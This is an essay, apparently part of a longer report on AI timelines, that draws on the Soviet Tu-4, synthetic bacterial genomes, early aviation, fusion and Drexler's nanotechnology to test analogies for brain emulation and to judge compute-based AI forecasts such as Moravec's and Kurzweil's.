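Metal sheet was one of the main difficulties. The B-29's skin was usually 1/16 inch (1.5875 mm) thick, and Soviet mills couldn't produce that because they worked in metric sizes. Tupolev's engineers had to work out how strong each panel needed to be and then choose a Soviet thickness between 0.8 and 1.8 mm. If they had always rounded up, the bomber would have been too heavy. The finished copy weighed only 1% more than the original. The engineers also had to find out what the plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were made of.

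So the engineers had to understand the aeroplane to copy it. They could measure a panel's thickness, but to replace the panel with something they could make, they also had to work out how thick it needed to be.

They also left several important things uncopied:

- The engines were a Soviet design, the ASh-73TK. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* notes that its cylinders resembled those of an American engine that Soviet factories had built under licence.
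- Soviet 23 mm cannon replaced the American machine guns.
- Soviet industry couldn't make tyres that large, so agents bought them in the West as war surplus.

The Soviet engineers did copy the remote-controlled gun system, which used analog computers and which Western observers had thought was beyond Soviet ability. They also copied a repair patch on the fuselage because they feared the secret police would treat any visible difference as disobedience.

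The Soviet Union already had most of what it needed to copy the B-29 before the bombers arrived. Soviet designers had led the world in large bombers in the 1930s, factories had built Wright engines under licence for years, and the aircraft industry had just produced tens of thousands of warplanes. A country without aluminium mills or engine factories could have captured the same three bombers and been unable to copy them. The Tu-4 therefore gives an upper bound on how hard it was for the Soviet Union of 1945 to build such a bomber. For a country without a similar industry, the bound must also include the work of creating one.

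It is hard to say how much time copying saved. Boeing's first prototype flew in 1942, about two years after the US Army ordered it, so the copy took nearly as long to fly as the original. The comparison slightly favours Boeing, because the first Tu-4 came off a production line and needed factories ready to build more. The whole B-29 programme cost about $3 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine gives no total for the Tu-4 but says it was also its country's most expensive aviation project up to then.

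Tupolev would have preferred to finish his own bomber, the Samolet 64. FAS describes its planned characteristics as similar to the B-29's, and Tupolev thought it could exceed the B-29 in range and payload. But it was behind schedule and lacked essential navigation and bombing equipment. Stalin cancelled it when he ordered a copy of the B-29, so it is unknown which bomber would have been ready first.

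Even though it was copying an existing aircraft, the Soviet Union also ran into the problems of a new one. CBS News' *Piece By Piece* quotes the director of the Tupolev Museum as saying that the Tu-4's engines caught fire just as the American ones did.

### Copying and shrinking a bacterial genome

In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute manufactured the entire genome of the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell then grew and divided under the control of the new genome. *The Promise and Challenge of Digital Biology* (Minie and Samudrala, 2013) describes this as "rebooting" a cell from a digital template. The genome had about 1.08 million base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, and the project cost about $40 million.

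One missing base pair in a gene that the cell needs to start copying its DNA held the team up for many weeks. The genome failed because of it, although much larger mistakes elsewhere had no visible effect. The team found the fault by building genomes that were part natural and part synthetic and seeing which synthetic segment stopped the cell from living.

The team didn't have to know what every gene did, because they reproduced the natural sequence almost unchanged. But they copied only the genome, and the recipient cell supplied the membrane and all the machinery that reads DNA, much as Soviet industry supplied the engines for the Tu-4.

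The team then tried to design the smallest genome that would keep a cell alive. Their first design, based on what biologists knew about the genes and on limited experiments, didn't produce a living cell because they had removed too many genes that a cell can almost do without. After three rounds of designing, building and testing, they succeeded in 2016 with a genome of about 531,000 base pairs, which they called JCVI-syn3.0. *Exploring lipid diversity and minimalism to define membrane requirements for synthetic cells* reports that it has 438 genes for proteins and 35 for RNA. The team didn't know what 149 of these 473 genes did. Biologists have since worked out what some of them do, but *Towards a synthetic cell cycle* reports that about 20% of the 481 genes in a later version still have no known function.

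This is good evidence for the main claim behind emulation, that engineers can copy a working system without fully understanding it. The full copy, made by 2010 without a complete theory of the cell, worked because it included genes that nobody understood. The first attempt at a simpler design failed because researchers did not understand those genes well enough.

A cell built from scratch arrived only in 2026, 16 years after the copied one, and it is simpler. University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) announced the cell, called SpudCell. Kate Adamala's team assembled it entirely from non-living chemicals, and it feeds, grows, copies its genome and divides. The Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (2026) reports that its genome has 90,000 base pairs, about a sixth as many as JCVI-syn3.0's, spread over seven pieces of DNA. A variant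 with a useful mutation outgrew the original within five generations. But the team still has to combine the seven pieces into a more stable genome and add more molecular machinery.

### Simulating the minimal cell

Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated a version of the minimal cell, JCVI-syn3A, through a whole cycle of growth and division in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*. Their model includes every gene, the chemistry of the cell's metabolism and the positions of its molecules.

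According to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026), simulating each cell cycle took four to six days on two graphics processors. A real cell completes the cycle in 105 minutes, so the simulation was 55 to 82 times slower. The team ran 50 simulations, using 15,000 processor-hours.

Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reports that the length of the simulated cell cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one. The model also matched measurements such as the number of ribosomes, the cell's protein factories. These matches aren't a completely independent test, because the team used images of real cells to constrain how the simulated cell grew and repeatedly refined the model against experiments.

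The model averages the movements within each molecule rather than representing every atom. More detailed models are still hard to build, even for a cell this small. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes one that represents small groups of atoms. It has half the diameter of the real cell, and so about an eighth of the volume, to keep the computation manageable.

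The simulation also gives a rough idea of what this much detail would require in a brain:

1. A cell 400 nanometres across has a volume of about 0.034 cubic micrometres. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ cubic micrometres, or 3.6 × 10¹⁶ such cells.
2. At two processors per cell, the brain would need 7 × 10¹⁶ processors to run about 80 times slower than life, or 6 × 10¹⁸ to keep up with it.
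3. If each processor performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the total is about 6 × 10³¹ to 6 × 10³² FLOP/s.

This estimate is somewhat above the 10³⁰ FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gives for level 9, which tracks where molecular complexes are in each cell. Brain tissue may be easier to simulate than a tightly packed bacterium, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Nobody could run the simulation even if it needed 100 times less computing power, so a practical brain emulation has to leave out most of what this model includes.

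### Conditions for a successful copy

These projects had four advantages in common, which the table compares with the situation for a human brain.

| Condition | 6502 | Tu-4 | Bacterial genome | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can read the parts | Yes, from photographs | Yes, though some materials needed analysis | Yes, every base pair | Wiring only, at a very high price |
| They can make the copy | Yes, on an ordinary computer | Yes, with Soviet substitutes | Yes, using a living cell | Only if a fairly simple model is enough |
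| They can locate errors | Yes, while tracing | Yes, by inspecting each part | Yes, by mixing natural and synthetic DNA | No known method |
| They can test the original beside the copy | Yes | Yes, with two spare bombers | Yes | Hardly, because the scan destroys the brain |

**Reading the parts** means finding out what they do as well as where they are. The Visual6502 team could look up how a transistor works, but nobody can look up how each type of human neuron responds to its inputs. Accuracy also matters, because at a rate of eight errors in 20,000 components, a map of 10¹⁴ synapses would contain 40 billion errors. A brain can probably tolerate a great many wrong synapses, but nobody knows which errors it could not survive. The bacterial genome tolerated large mistakes in some places but not a single missing letter in another.

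A brain compares best with the other cases at the stage of making the copy. Engineers don't have to grow neurons, and chip factories already produce hardware that could run the simpler models. But a computer only carries out the equations it is given, and modellers still lack reliable equations for most human brain cells. Soviet factories, by contrast, had made engines, guns and aluminium panels long before anyone there saw a B-29.

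In the other cases, people could **locate errors** by examining or replacing one piece at a time. Tupolev's inspectors, for example, could reject a single bad altimeter. But with existing technology, engineers can't replace a region of a living person's brain with a software model and watch what happens. They could test small circuits separately, as the makers of the fly models did, but only circuits they already understood.

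**Testing the original beside the copy** is the condition that a human brain meets least well. The builders of *The MOnSter 6502*, a version of the processor made from individual transistors, could test it by plugging it into the processor sockets of a few homebrew computers that could run at variable speed. Someone could interview a person before the scan and ask the emulation the same questions afterwards. A wrong answer would show that the copy was faulty, but not which of its 86 billion neurons caused the error.

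The other projects also had spare originals. Factories made millions of 6502s, and a bacterium produces near-identical copies of itself, so engineers could destroy one specimen and compare their work with another. No two people have the same brain, but laboratory animals are a partial substitute because researchers can run further tests on a scanned animal's close relatives. Engineers would probably have to emulate several animals successfully before they could trust a human emulation, so an upper bound based on copying a human brain should include the effort of those earlier projects.

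## Cases where nature supplied the working example

Tupolev's engineers could copy the B-29 because other people had built it from materials that Soviet industry could replace or imitate. Birds, the Sun and living cells are also working examples, but they were not manufactured. They convinced people that flight, fusion power and molecular machines were possible, but gave no indication of how long each would take to develop or what it would cost.

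### What Newcomb thought birds proved

The astronomer Simon Newcomb published an essay called "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine" on 22 October 1903, according to Today in Science History. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight eight weeks later. In the essay, which he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, Newcomb considers the popular argument that people must be able to do anything a bird can do. He answers that "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly", for these reasons:

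- A bird has its own brain, but a flying machine has to carry a pilot. That adds about 150 pounds of dead weight, more than any flying bird weighs.
- No engine can push and pull as flexibly as a muscle.
- Only speed holds the machine up, so the pilot can't stop without falling. A ship floats while its crew repairs the engine, but an engine failure in the air would be fatal.
- Large machines are at a disadvantage. Doubling every dimension makes a machine 2³ = 8 times as heavy but gives it only 2² = 4 times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to support twice the weight.

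In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Newcomb had already used the last point to predict that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought a machine that could carry a person would need a new metal or a new force.

Newcomb's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't rule out large machines. A wing's lift grows with the square of its speed, so a wing with twice the load per square foot has to move only √2 (about 1.41) times as fast. If drag stays in proportion to weight, the machine needs 1.41 times as much engine power per pound. Newcomb knew that a fast enough wing could carry any weight, but he doubted that anyone could build a light enough engine and a strong enough machine.

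Engines were improving quickly, however. In 1901 the engineer Octave Chanute introduced a lecture by Wilbur Wright, published as *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, and reported that the lightest steam engines had gone from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years. By the scaling rule above, this sixfold improvement is enough for about five doublings in size, provided that the structure stays strong enough.

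Newcomb nevertheless claimed to have shown, as conclusively as anyone can show a physical fact, that no combination of known materials, machines and forces would carry people long distances through the air. That claim sets a lower bound on the difficulty of flight for every possible design, but his argument did not cover every design. When Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that engineers could avoid the scaling problem by changing the design as they made it bigger, Newcomb agreed and said that his law applied only to machines built on the same model.

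He was right that birds prove less than enthusiasts claimed. The flight of a condor doesn't settle whether something ten times as heavy can fly. But he treated this gap in the enthusiasts' argument as evidence for the opposite conclusion. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported that he still didn't share the public's belief that aviation was making great progress.

### Why fixed wings succeeded and flapping failed

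A bird's wing holds the bird up, pushes it forward and helps steer it in the same stroke. Inventors who built flapping machines had to achieve all of this at once, with wings that kept changing shape and reversing direction. The aerospace engineer Sergey Shkarayev, quoted in Live Science's *The Flaws of Human Flight*, says that flapping is too complex to copy easily and that people found it much simpler to use fixed wings, as soaring birds do. They added a propeller to provide the thrust that birds get from flapping.

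In 1799, the English engineer George Cayley sketched a machine with a fixed wing and a separate means of propulsion. Separating lift from propulsion let later inventors study one problem at a time. Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, lists three problems: wings, engines, and balancing and steering. He considered the first two largely solved because an 8,000-pound machine had already lifted itself off the ground. That machine failed because nobody could balance or steer it.

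The German inventor Otto Lilienthal had worked on balance without an engine. He jumped from hills with a pair of wings and let gravity pull him forward, making about 2,000 glides before a fall killed him in 1896. The Wrights calculated that he had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. They decided the main obstacle was lack of practice, so they designed a glider they could also fly as a kite in a strong wind.

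In their first season, in 1900, the Wright brothers glided for only about two minutes in total. The wings produced much less lift than the published tables predicted, and the frame met much less air resistance than they had expected. But their new controls worked. A small surface in front of the wings steered the glider up and down, and twisting the wings kept it level far better than Lilienthal's method of shifting the pilot's weight.

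Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a much better engine and more money than the Wright brothers. Linda Hall Library says that his funding included $50,000 from the US War Department. According to *Manned Flight Attempts*, his engine produced 52 horsepower and weighed 124 pounds. Monash University records that on 7 October 1903 his aircraft caught on its launching mechanism and fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights flew that December with a 12-horsepower engine.

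Birds were a poor model for aircraft, although they helped in some ways. Soaring birds showed that a wing could provide lift without flapping, but Wilbur Wright complained that birds balance so well that observers don't notice the skill. He said people appreciate it only when they try to imitate it.

### Kokotajlo's argument from birds to brains

Forecasters who expect AGI to be a long way off often point out how complicated, mysterious or efficient the brain is. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), objects to arguments that take this form:

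1. The brain has some property X, which seems important to how it works.
2. Nobody knows how to give an AI system property X.
3. Evolution took a long time to produce X.
4. So transformative AI is not near.

He asks readers to suppose that building such an AI is actually easy, and takes only a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long as a human lifetime. He argues that human brains would look exactly as they do now, because:

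- Evolved things are usually hard for people to understand, even when a simple design would do the same job.
- A brain ten times bigger would need ten times the energy, make it harder to move and cause trouble at birth. Natural selection would favour clever shortcuts that fit the same abilities into a smaller brain.
- Animals with a childhood ten times longer would be more likely to die before they could breed, so selection would favour instincts over learning.
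- Evolution tries out millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so it finds complicated refinements at no extra cost.
- An animal with a simple, capable brain and no instincts might not bother to reproduce. Much of the brain's complexity may control what animals want, and add nothing to what they can do.

The argument is easy to express in terms of probability:

odds that AI is hard, after looking at the brain = odds before × P(complex brain if AI is hard) ÷ P(complex brain if AI is easy)

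Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is hard. If she thinks the brain is 99% likely to be complex if AI is hard and 95% likely if AI is easy, learning that it is complex raises her estimate only to 51%.

Planes are an example of a simple, wasteful design that works. The research group AI Impacts (2020) compared how far different flyers can carry a kilogram on one joule of energy. The wandering albatross manages about 2.2 metres and the Wright Flyer about 0.04, so the first successful aeroplane was roughly 50 times less efficient than the bird. A Boeing 747 reaches about 0.6. Only the Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone added to the comparison in 2022, beats the albatross, with about 110, and it came about a century after the Wright Flyer.

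Kokotajlo accepts that an argument from a property of the brain can be good if it shows that AI needs the property and that developers won't find a way to provide it soon after they have enough computing power. His example is data efficiency, where he thinks sceptics can make a decent case. People learn from far fewer examples than AI systems do. An AI that was slow to learn how to run a company might make ruinous mistakes first, or the world might change before it finished learning. He is not persuaded, because someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight would have to wait for energy efficiency or for control. Flight didn't need the efficiency, and control was easier to achieve than it had looked.

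This is a good reply to people who only list ways brains differ from computers. But it gives no reason to think that AI is easy, since the brain would look the same whether AI was easy or hard. Kokotajlo needs a second argument to support that claim, and he bases it on engines.

### Engines and bird muscle

Kokotajlo guessed that people would be able to fly soon after their engines produced as much power for their weight as a bird's muscles do. He then had a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collect data on engines, and the data supported the guess. The corresponding milestone for AI would be training a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. Kokotajlo argues that passing this milestone would make a working design easier to find but wouldn't make every design work, just as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine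 100 times as powerful.

Other sources give similar figures. According to *1903 Engine*, the Wrights' engine weighed 180 pounds, so its 12 horsepower comes to about 110 watts per kilogram. *Building a Bird*, a study of how young birds use their wings, gives 60 to 190 watts per kilogram for flight muscle. *Birds repurpose the role of drag and lift to take off* reports an average of 211 watts per kilogram for small parrots on short flights.

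| Source of power | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Locomotive, about 1886 | 8 |
| Lightest steam engine, about 1886 | 27 |
| Lightest steam engines, 1901 | 160 |
| Gas engines, 1901 | 110 to 130 |
| The Wrights' engine, 1903 | 110 |
| Langley's engine, 1903 | 690 |
| Bird flight muscle | 60 to 211 |

The table supports Kokotajlo on the decade in which powered flight arrived. In 1886 the lightest engines produced far less power for their weight than most bird muscle, and by 1901 they were level with it. The table also shows that a good engine wasn't enough, since Langley's was six times better than the Wrights' and his aircraft still failed. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, while engines determined when. But if control had been as hard as flapping, engines could have matched birds decades before anyone flew. One of Kokotajlo's own examples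 of how extra power could replace insight had a control problem. He described a simple craft with rotors on its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady, but later admitted that the low centre of gravity wouldn't have done so.

Using birds as a benchmark is a much older idea. In *Flying*, an 1853 letter to Scientific American, a reader suggested that naturalists measure the power-to-weight ratio of birds, and said that a machine with a lower ratio would inevitably fail. Birds' ratio worked well as a milestone but was wrong as a lower bound. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle produces about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle, yet in 1979 a cyclist pedalled an aircraft, the Gossamer Albatross, across the English Channel. Its builders compensated with very large, light wings and a low speed.

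A common objection is that flight may be a misleadingly easy case, since insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved it separately, whereas human-level intelligence has evolved only once. This weakens the comparison between engines and computers, but not the argument that we should expect a complex brain either way. It is also unclear how much we can infer about engineering from the number of times a trait has evolved. No animal has evolved a propeller, yet inventors were using propellers to drive airships by 1852.

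Kokotajlo himself calls flight weak evidence and says he would like to see more cases in which people tried to build something nature already had. Fusion is one such case, and it is much less encouraging.

### Fusion and the Sun

In fusion, light atomic nuclei join to make heavier ones and release energy. The physicist Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that this powers the stars, and by 1939 Hans Bethe had worked out the main reactions. Since then nobody has seriously doubted that fusion can release enormous amounts of energy for billions of years.

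The Sun is a very weak power source for its size. It produces 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts from a volume of 1.4 × 10²⁷ cubic metres, which averages about 0.3 watts per cubic metre. Even its centre produces only about 280 watts per cubic metre. A resting person gives off about 100 watts from 0.07 cubic metres, or about 1,400 watts per cubic metre.

Fusion in the Sun is slow because two protons can fuse only if one of them turns into a neutron as they collide, which almost never happens. An average proton in the core takes billions of years to fuse. The Sun still shines brightly because it has 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms of material, and its gravity holds the hot core together without any walls.

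Suppose engineers could somehow reproduce the centre of the Sun. A power station that needs a billion watts of heat would require

10⁹ ÷ 280 ≈ 3.6 million cubic metres

of gas at 15 million °C. At the density of the Sun's centre, about 150,000 kilograms per cubic metre, this would weigh more than 500 million tonnes. The engineers would also have to contain it at about 250 billion times atmospheric pressure.

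Reactor designers therefore use a different reaction, fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen that react far more readily than ordinary protons. They also hold the fuel differently. Most large projects use a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a thin gas at around 150 million °C, ten times hotter than the Sun's core. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, should produce 500 million watts from about 840 cubic metres of gas. That is about 600,000 watts per cubic metre, roughly 2,000 times the power density at the centre of the Sun.

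The Sun gave designers none of these targets. They came from laboratory measurements of how fast different nuclei react. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson used such measurements to work out when a reactor would produce more energy than it loses. In a later form, his condition for deuterium and tritium is roughly

density × temperature × time the gas holds its heat ≥ 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

where density is the number of nuclei per cubic metre and a keV, used here as a unit of temperature, is about 11.6 million °C.

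This formula gave forecasters a key variable at least as good as the power-to-weight ratio of engines was for flight. The Japanese tokamak JT-60U reached about half the required value in the 1990s. Someone reasoning from the history of flight might have expected a fusion power station within a few years, but three decades later there still isn't one. Funding and the difficulty of running projects shared among many governments caused part of the delay. Engineers also need materials that can survive years of bombardment by neutrons, and a way to make tritium, which is scarce in nature.

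As of October 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. The main results and plans are:

- In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. Its lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to produce that light.
- In 2023 the European tokamak JET produced 69 megajoules in about five seconds, a record for a tokamak, but less energy than went into heating the gas.
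- ITER's managers once planned to switch it on in 2016. Under the schedule they announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034 and work with deuterium and tritium in 2039. ITER will not generate electricity.
- The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems was assembling a smaller tokamak, SPARC, in early 2026 and planned to start it in 2027.
- Another American company, Helion, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028.

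In 1952, 13 years after Bethe's paper, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses a nuclear fission explosion to compress and heat the fusion fuel. Developing a fusion power station has already taken more than 80 years. The Sun was the same existence proof for both, so it can't explain the difference in how long they took.

### Drexler and the machinery of cells

Cells contain machines that build other molecules from instructions. A ribosome reads a strand of RNA three letters at a time and adds the matching amino acid to a growing chain, which folds into a protein. In bacteria it adds up to about 20 amino acids a second. A different strand gives a different protein, so the ribosome is programmable in much the same way as a machine tool that follows a list of instructions.

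In a 1981 paper, the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that cells prove molecular machinery is possible. He proposed that people design new proteins, use them to build better machines, and use those to build better ones still. *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", devices that would build almost any stable structure by holding reactive molecules in exact positions and bonding them together. His later designs worked in a vacuum and used stiff materials similar to diamond. No organism builds things this way, so the evidence from biology supports the first step of his plan, designing new proteins, much better than the last.

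Drexler tried to bridge the gap with what he called exploratory engineering. An ordinary engineer has to build something that works at an acceptable price with the tools available. An exploratory engineer asks what known physics allows, given tools that nobody has yet, and follows different rules:

1. Use only physical laws that scientists already understand well.
2. Choose parts that are easy to analyse, even if others would perform better.
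3. Where the calculations are uncertain, leave wide safety margins.
4. Claim only that something at least this good is possible, without predicting that anyone will build this design.

In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler designed a computer that calculates with sliding rods. He estimated that a processor with a million switches would fit in a cube 400 nanometres wide and carry out about a billion instructions per second on 60 billionths of a watt. He expected electronic computers of that size to be faster, but mechanical rods were easier to analyse with confidence.

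Such a design resembles an upper bound, because Drexler deliberately accepts a worse machine to be more certain that it would work. But it bounds only the performance of a finished machine and doesn't show how hard it would be to invent the tools to make it. Estimates of the computation needed to run a brain emulation have the same limitation.

### The dispute with Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could never work, for two reasons. In a chemical reaction, five to fifteen nearby atoms move together in a space about a nanometre wide. An assembler would need many tiny arms to control them all, and arms made of atoms are too thick to fit. The atoms would also stick to the arms and would not come off at the right moment.

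Drexler replied that ribosomes and enzymes build molecules precisely without such fingers. An assembler could likewise bring two molecules together in the right position and let them react by ordinary chemistry. When the argument continued in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that this would limit Drexler to what enzymes can make. Enzymes work in water, he argued, and life has never made steel or a crystal of silicon. He asked what chemistry Drexler would use without water.

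Drexler answered that his assemblers would not use enzymes and would work more like a factory, with conveyors and positioning devices instead of molecules drifting through liquid. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together is not enough to make them react in the intended way.

Smalley's first argument fails because if precise construction required a separate finger for every atom, ribosomes couldn't work. His second argument is better, although enzymes do work in some organic solvents, because he correctly distinguishes what cells prove is possible from what Drexler had only calculated. Biology can't settle whether machines could build diamond in a vacuum, so Drexler needs reliable calculations or experiments.

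The experiments so far support him only a little. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee used a microscope tip and a voltage to bond a single carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom. In 2003 a Japanese team removed one silicon atom from a surface and put another in its place using mechanical force alone. These results count against the claim that such control is impossible, but moving one atom slowly is very different from making a useful object. In 2006 a US National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such manufacturing might reach, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler since.

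The first step of Drexler's plan went much better. In 2003 David Baker's laboratory designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and it folded as planned. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this line of work. His laboratory and others usually have bacteria make the proteins they design, so engineers in this field use nature's machinery directly.

### How the three cases compare

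| | Flight | Fusion | Molecular machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What nature proved | Animals heavier than air can fly by their own power | Fusion can release energy for billions of years | Molecular machines can build proteins to order |
| Could people use the natural method? | Soaring, yes; flapping, not for practical aircraft | No, it needs the mass of a star | Yes for proteins; no for diamond in a vacuum |
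| Which method won? | Fixed wings, a propeller and separate controls | Fission-driven bombs; no winner yet for power stations | Designed proteins made by living cells; no winner yet for assemblers |
| How long did it take? | 104 years from Cayley's design to the Wrights | 13 years from Bethe's paper to a bomb; 87 years so far for a power station | 22 years from Drexler's paper to a protein with a new shape; 45 years so far for an assembler |

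The delays depend heavily on the starting point. People had watched birds for thousands of years before Cayley drew his design, and they had seen the Sun for just as long before anyone knew what powered it. Three well-known cases are also too few to establish a typical delay, and historians remember the Wrights better than they remember inventors who failed.

Birds were a better guide to timing than the Sun was because a bird and an aeroplane both have to hold a weight up in the air, so engine builders could use the power of a bird's muscles as a reference. A reactor doesn't have to do what the Sun does, so its designers had no use for the Sun's mass or its power per cubic metre. How useful a brain's FLOP/s is as a guide to AI depends on how similar the brain's calculations are to those an AI needs, and people who study brain efficiency still disagree about that.

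## Turning a cost into a date, and how past attempts fared

An engineer in the 1890s could have plotted the power-to-weight ratio of engines and guessed when it would match that of a bird's muscles. A forecaster with an estimate of the computation AI needs can do something similar with the price of computers. Suppose that the computation costs C today, that a project can spend B, and that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every h years. After t years the cost falls to C ÷ 2^(t/h), so the project can afford it after

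wait = h × log₂(C ÷ B)

If the computation costs a thousand times the budget, its price has to halve about ten times, because log₂ 1,000 is 9.97. With a halving time of h = 2.5 years, that takes about 25 years.

If the true value of C is ten times the estimate, the price has to halve another 3.3 times, which delays the date by only 8.3 years. But estimates for the brain differ by much more than that. Most participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop expected an emulation to need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and a difference of seven powers of ten moves the date by 58 years.

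An error in the doubling time, h, changes the estimated wait by the same proportion. Bostrom's essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* reports that in December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Computing power had been doubling every two years, but the latest data suggested a doubling time as short as twelve months. Reaching 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain, would take 16 doublings, which gives 2013 with the shorter doubling time and 2029 with the longer one. The supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018.

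Budgets and programs change too. If budgets double every b years and better programs halve the computation required every a years, then

wait = log₂(C ÷ B) ÷ (1/h + 1/b + 1/a)

With h = 2.5, b = 5 and a = 2.5, the wait falls from 25 years to 10. Budgets can also fall. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that AI researchers had computers of about a million operations per second for some 35 years, until around 1990. The price of such a machine fell from a million dollars in the 1970s to tens of thousands by the mid-1980s, but research groups had moved from shared mainframes to their own small computers. Their budget per machine therefore fell along with the price, and the wait didn't get shorter.

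### What the formula doesn't date

An emulation also needs a scan and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a model, and it is only one way to build AI:

date of emulation = latest of (computing, scanning, neuroscience)

date of AI = earliest of (emulation, purpose-built AI, any other method)

The formula gives the earliest year in which a project could run an emulation at full speed, but AI could arrive before or after that year. Suppose a project can afford the computing in 2040, but nobody can scan a whole human brain until 2055 or interpret the scan until 2070. The emulation then arrives 30 years after the formula's date of 2040. If developers instead build AGI directly in 2035, AI arrives five years before that date.

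A forecaster who wants a latest date must therefore also assume that people will have learned how to use the computation by the time they can afford it. The best-known forecasts differ mainly in how they handle this assumption.

### Moravec's dates

In the early 1970s Moravec found that his laboratory's mainframe was much too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were already powerful enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec thought the computers were the problem, and he tried to work out how much power they lacked. His estimates changed over the years:

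| When | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | About 20 years later |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The estimate rose from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ because he switched from scaling up the retina by its number of neurons to scaling it up by volume.

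The 1988 forecast fits the formula well. $10,000 then bought roughly a million operations per second, so computing power per dollar had to grow by a factor of 10⁷, or 23 doublings. Over forty years, that means one doubling about every 1.7 years. Ten years later, his forecast required ten times the power at a tenth of the price, which adds 6.6 doublings, but the date hardly moved because prices had started to fall faster.

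The hardware arrived on time or early. Moravec says several supercomputers could do more than 10¹³ operations per second by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers to reach that speed for about $6 million. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, a $10,000 graphics processor could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, ten times the speed Moravec had wanted for that price.

Whether Moravec's 1988 forecast of AI failed depends on which date he meant. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* says he predicted strong AI for about 2010, when he expected a supercomputer to match the brain. In the preface to a later book, Moravec (1998, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*) describes the 1988 forecast as humanlike performance on $10,000 personal computers in forty years, which means 2028. He expected a gap between the two dates because, as he says in a passage that Grace (2015) quotes, nobody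 would waste a machine worth tens of millions of dollars on work that any person could do. If he meant 2028, the forecast isn't due yet. Moravec told *New York* magazine in July 2026 that it was more or less on track, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026).

Still, computers that met his estimate existed for two decades without producing AGI, because he had estimated only the computation needed to run a mind, not to train one. Training can require far more, as it did for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token, or piece of a word. At five tokens a second it needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so Moravec's 10¹³ FLOP/s machine could have run it, given enough memory. But training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, which would have taken the same machine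 more than 300 years.

Moravec had a reason to leave training out of his estimate. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a summary of the same interview, reports that he had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people would write by hand, whereas today's networks develop their abilities from data. If programmers supply the intelligence, creating it takes hardly any FLOP, but it does take their time and knowledge, which he had no way to estimate.

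### Kurzweil's dates and the price of an hour

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated that reproducing the brain's functions would take 10¹⁶ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach this speed by about 2010 and $1,000 computers by about 2020. He allowed extra time for software and predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test, by conversing like a person, in 2029.

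The supercomputer he predicted arrived only slightly late, when Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2011. But at Carlsmith's 2020 price, $1,000 bought only about 10¹³ FLOP/s, a thousandth of what his cheap computer needed. With h = 2.5, closing that gap would take another 25 years.

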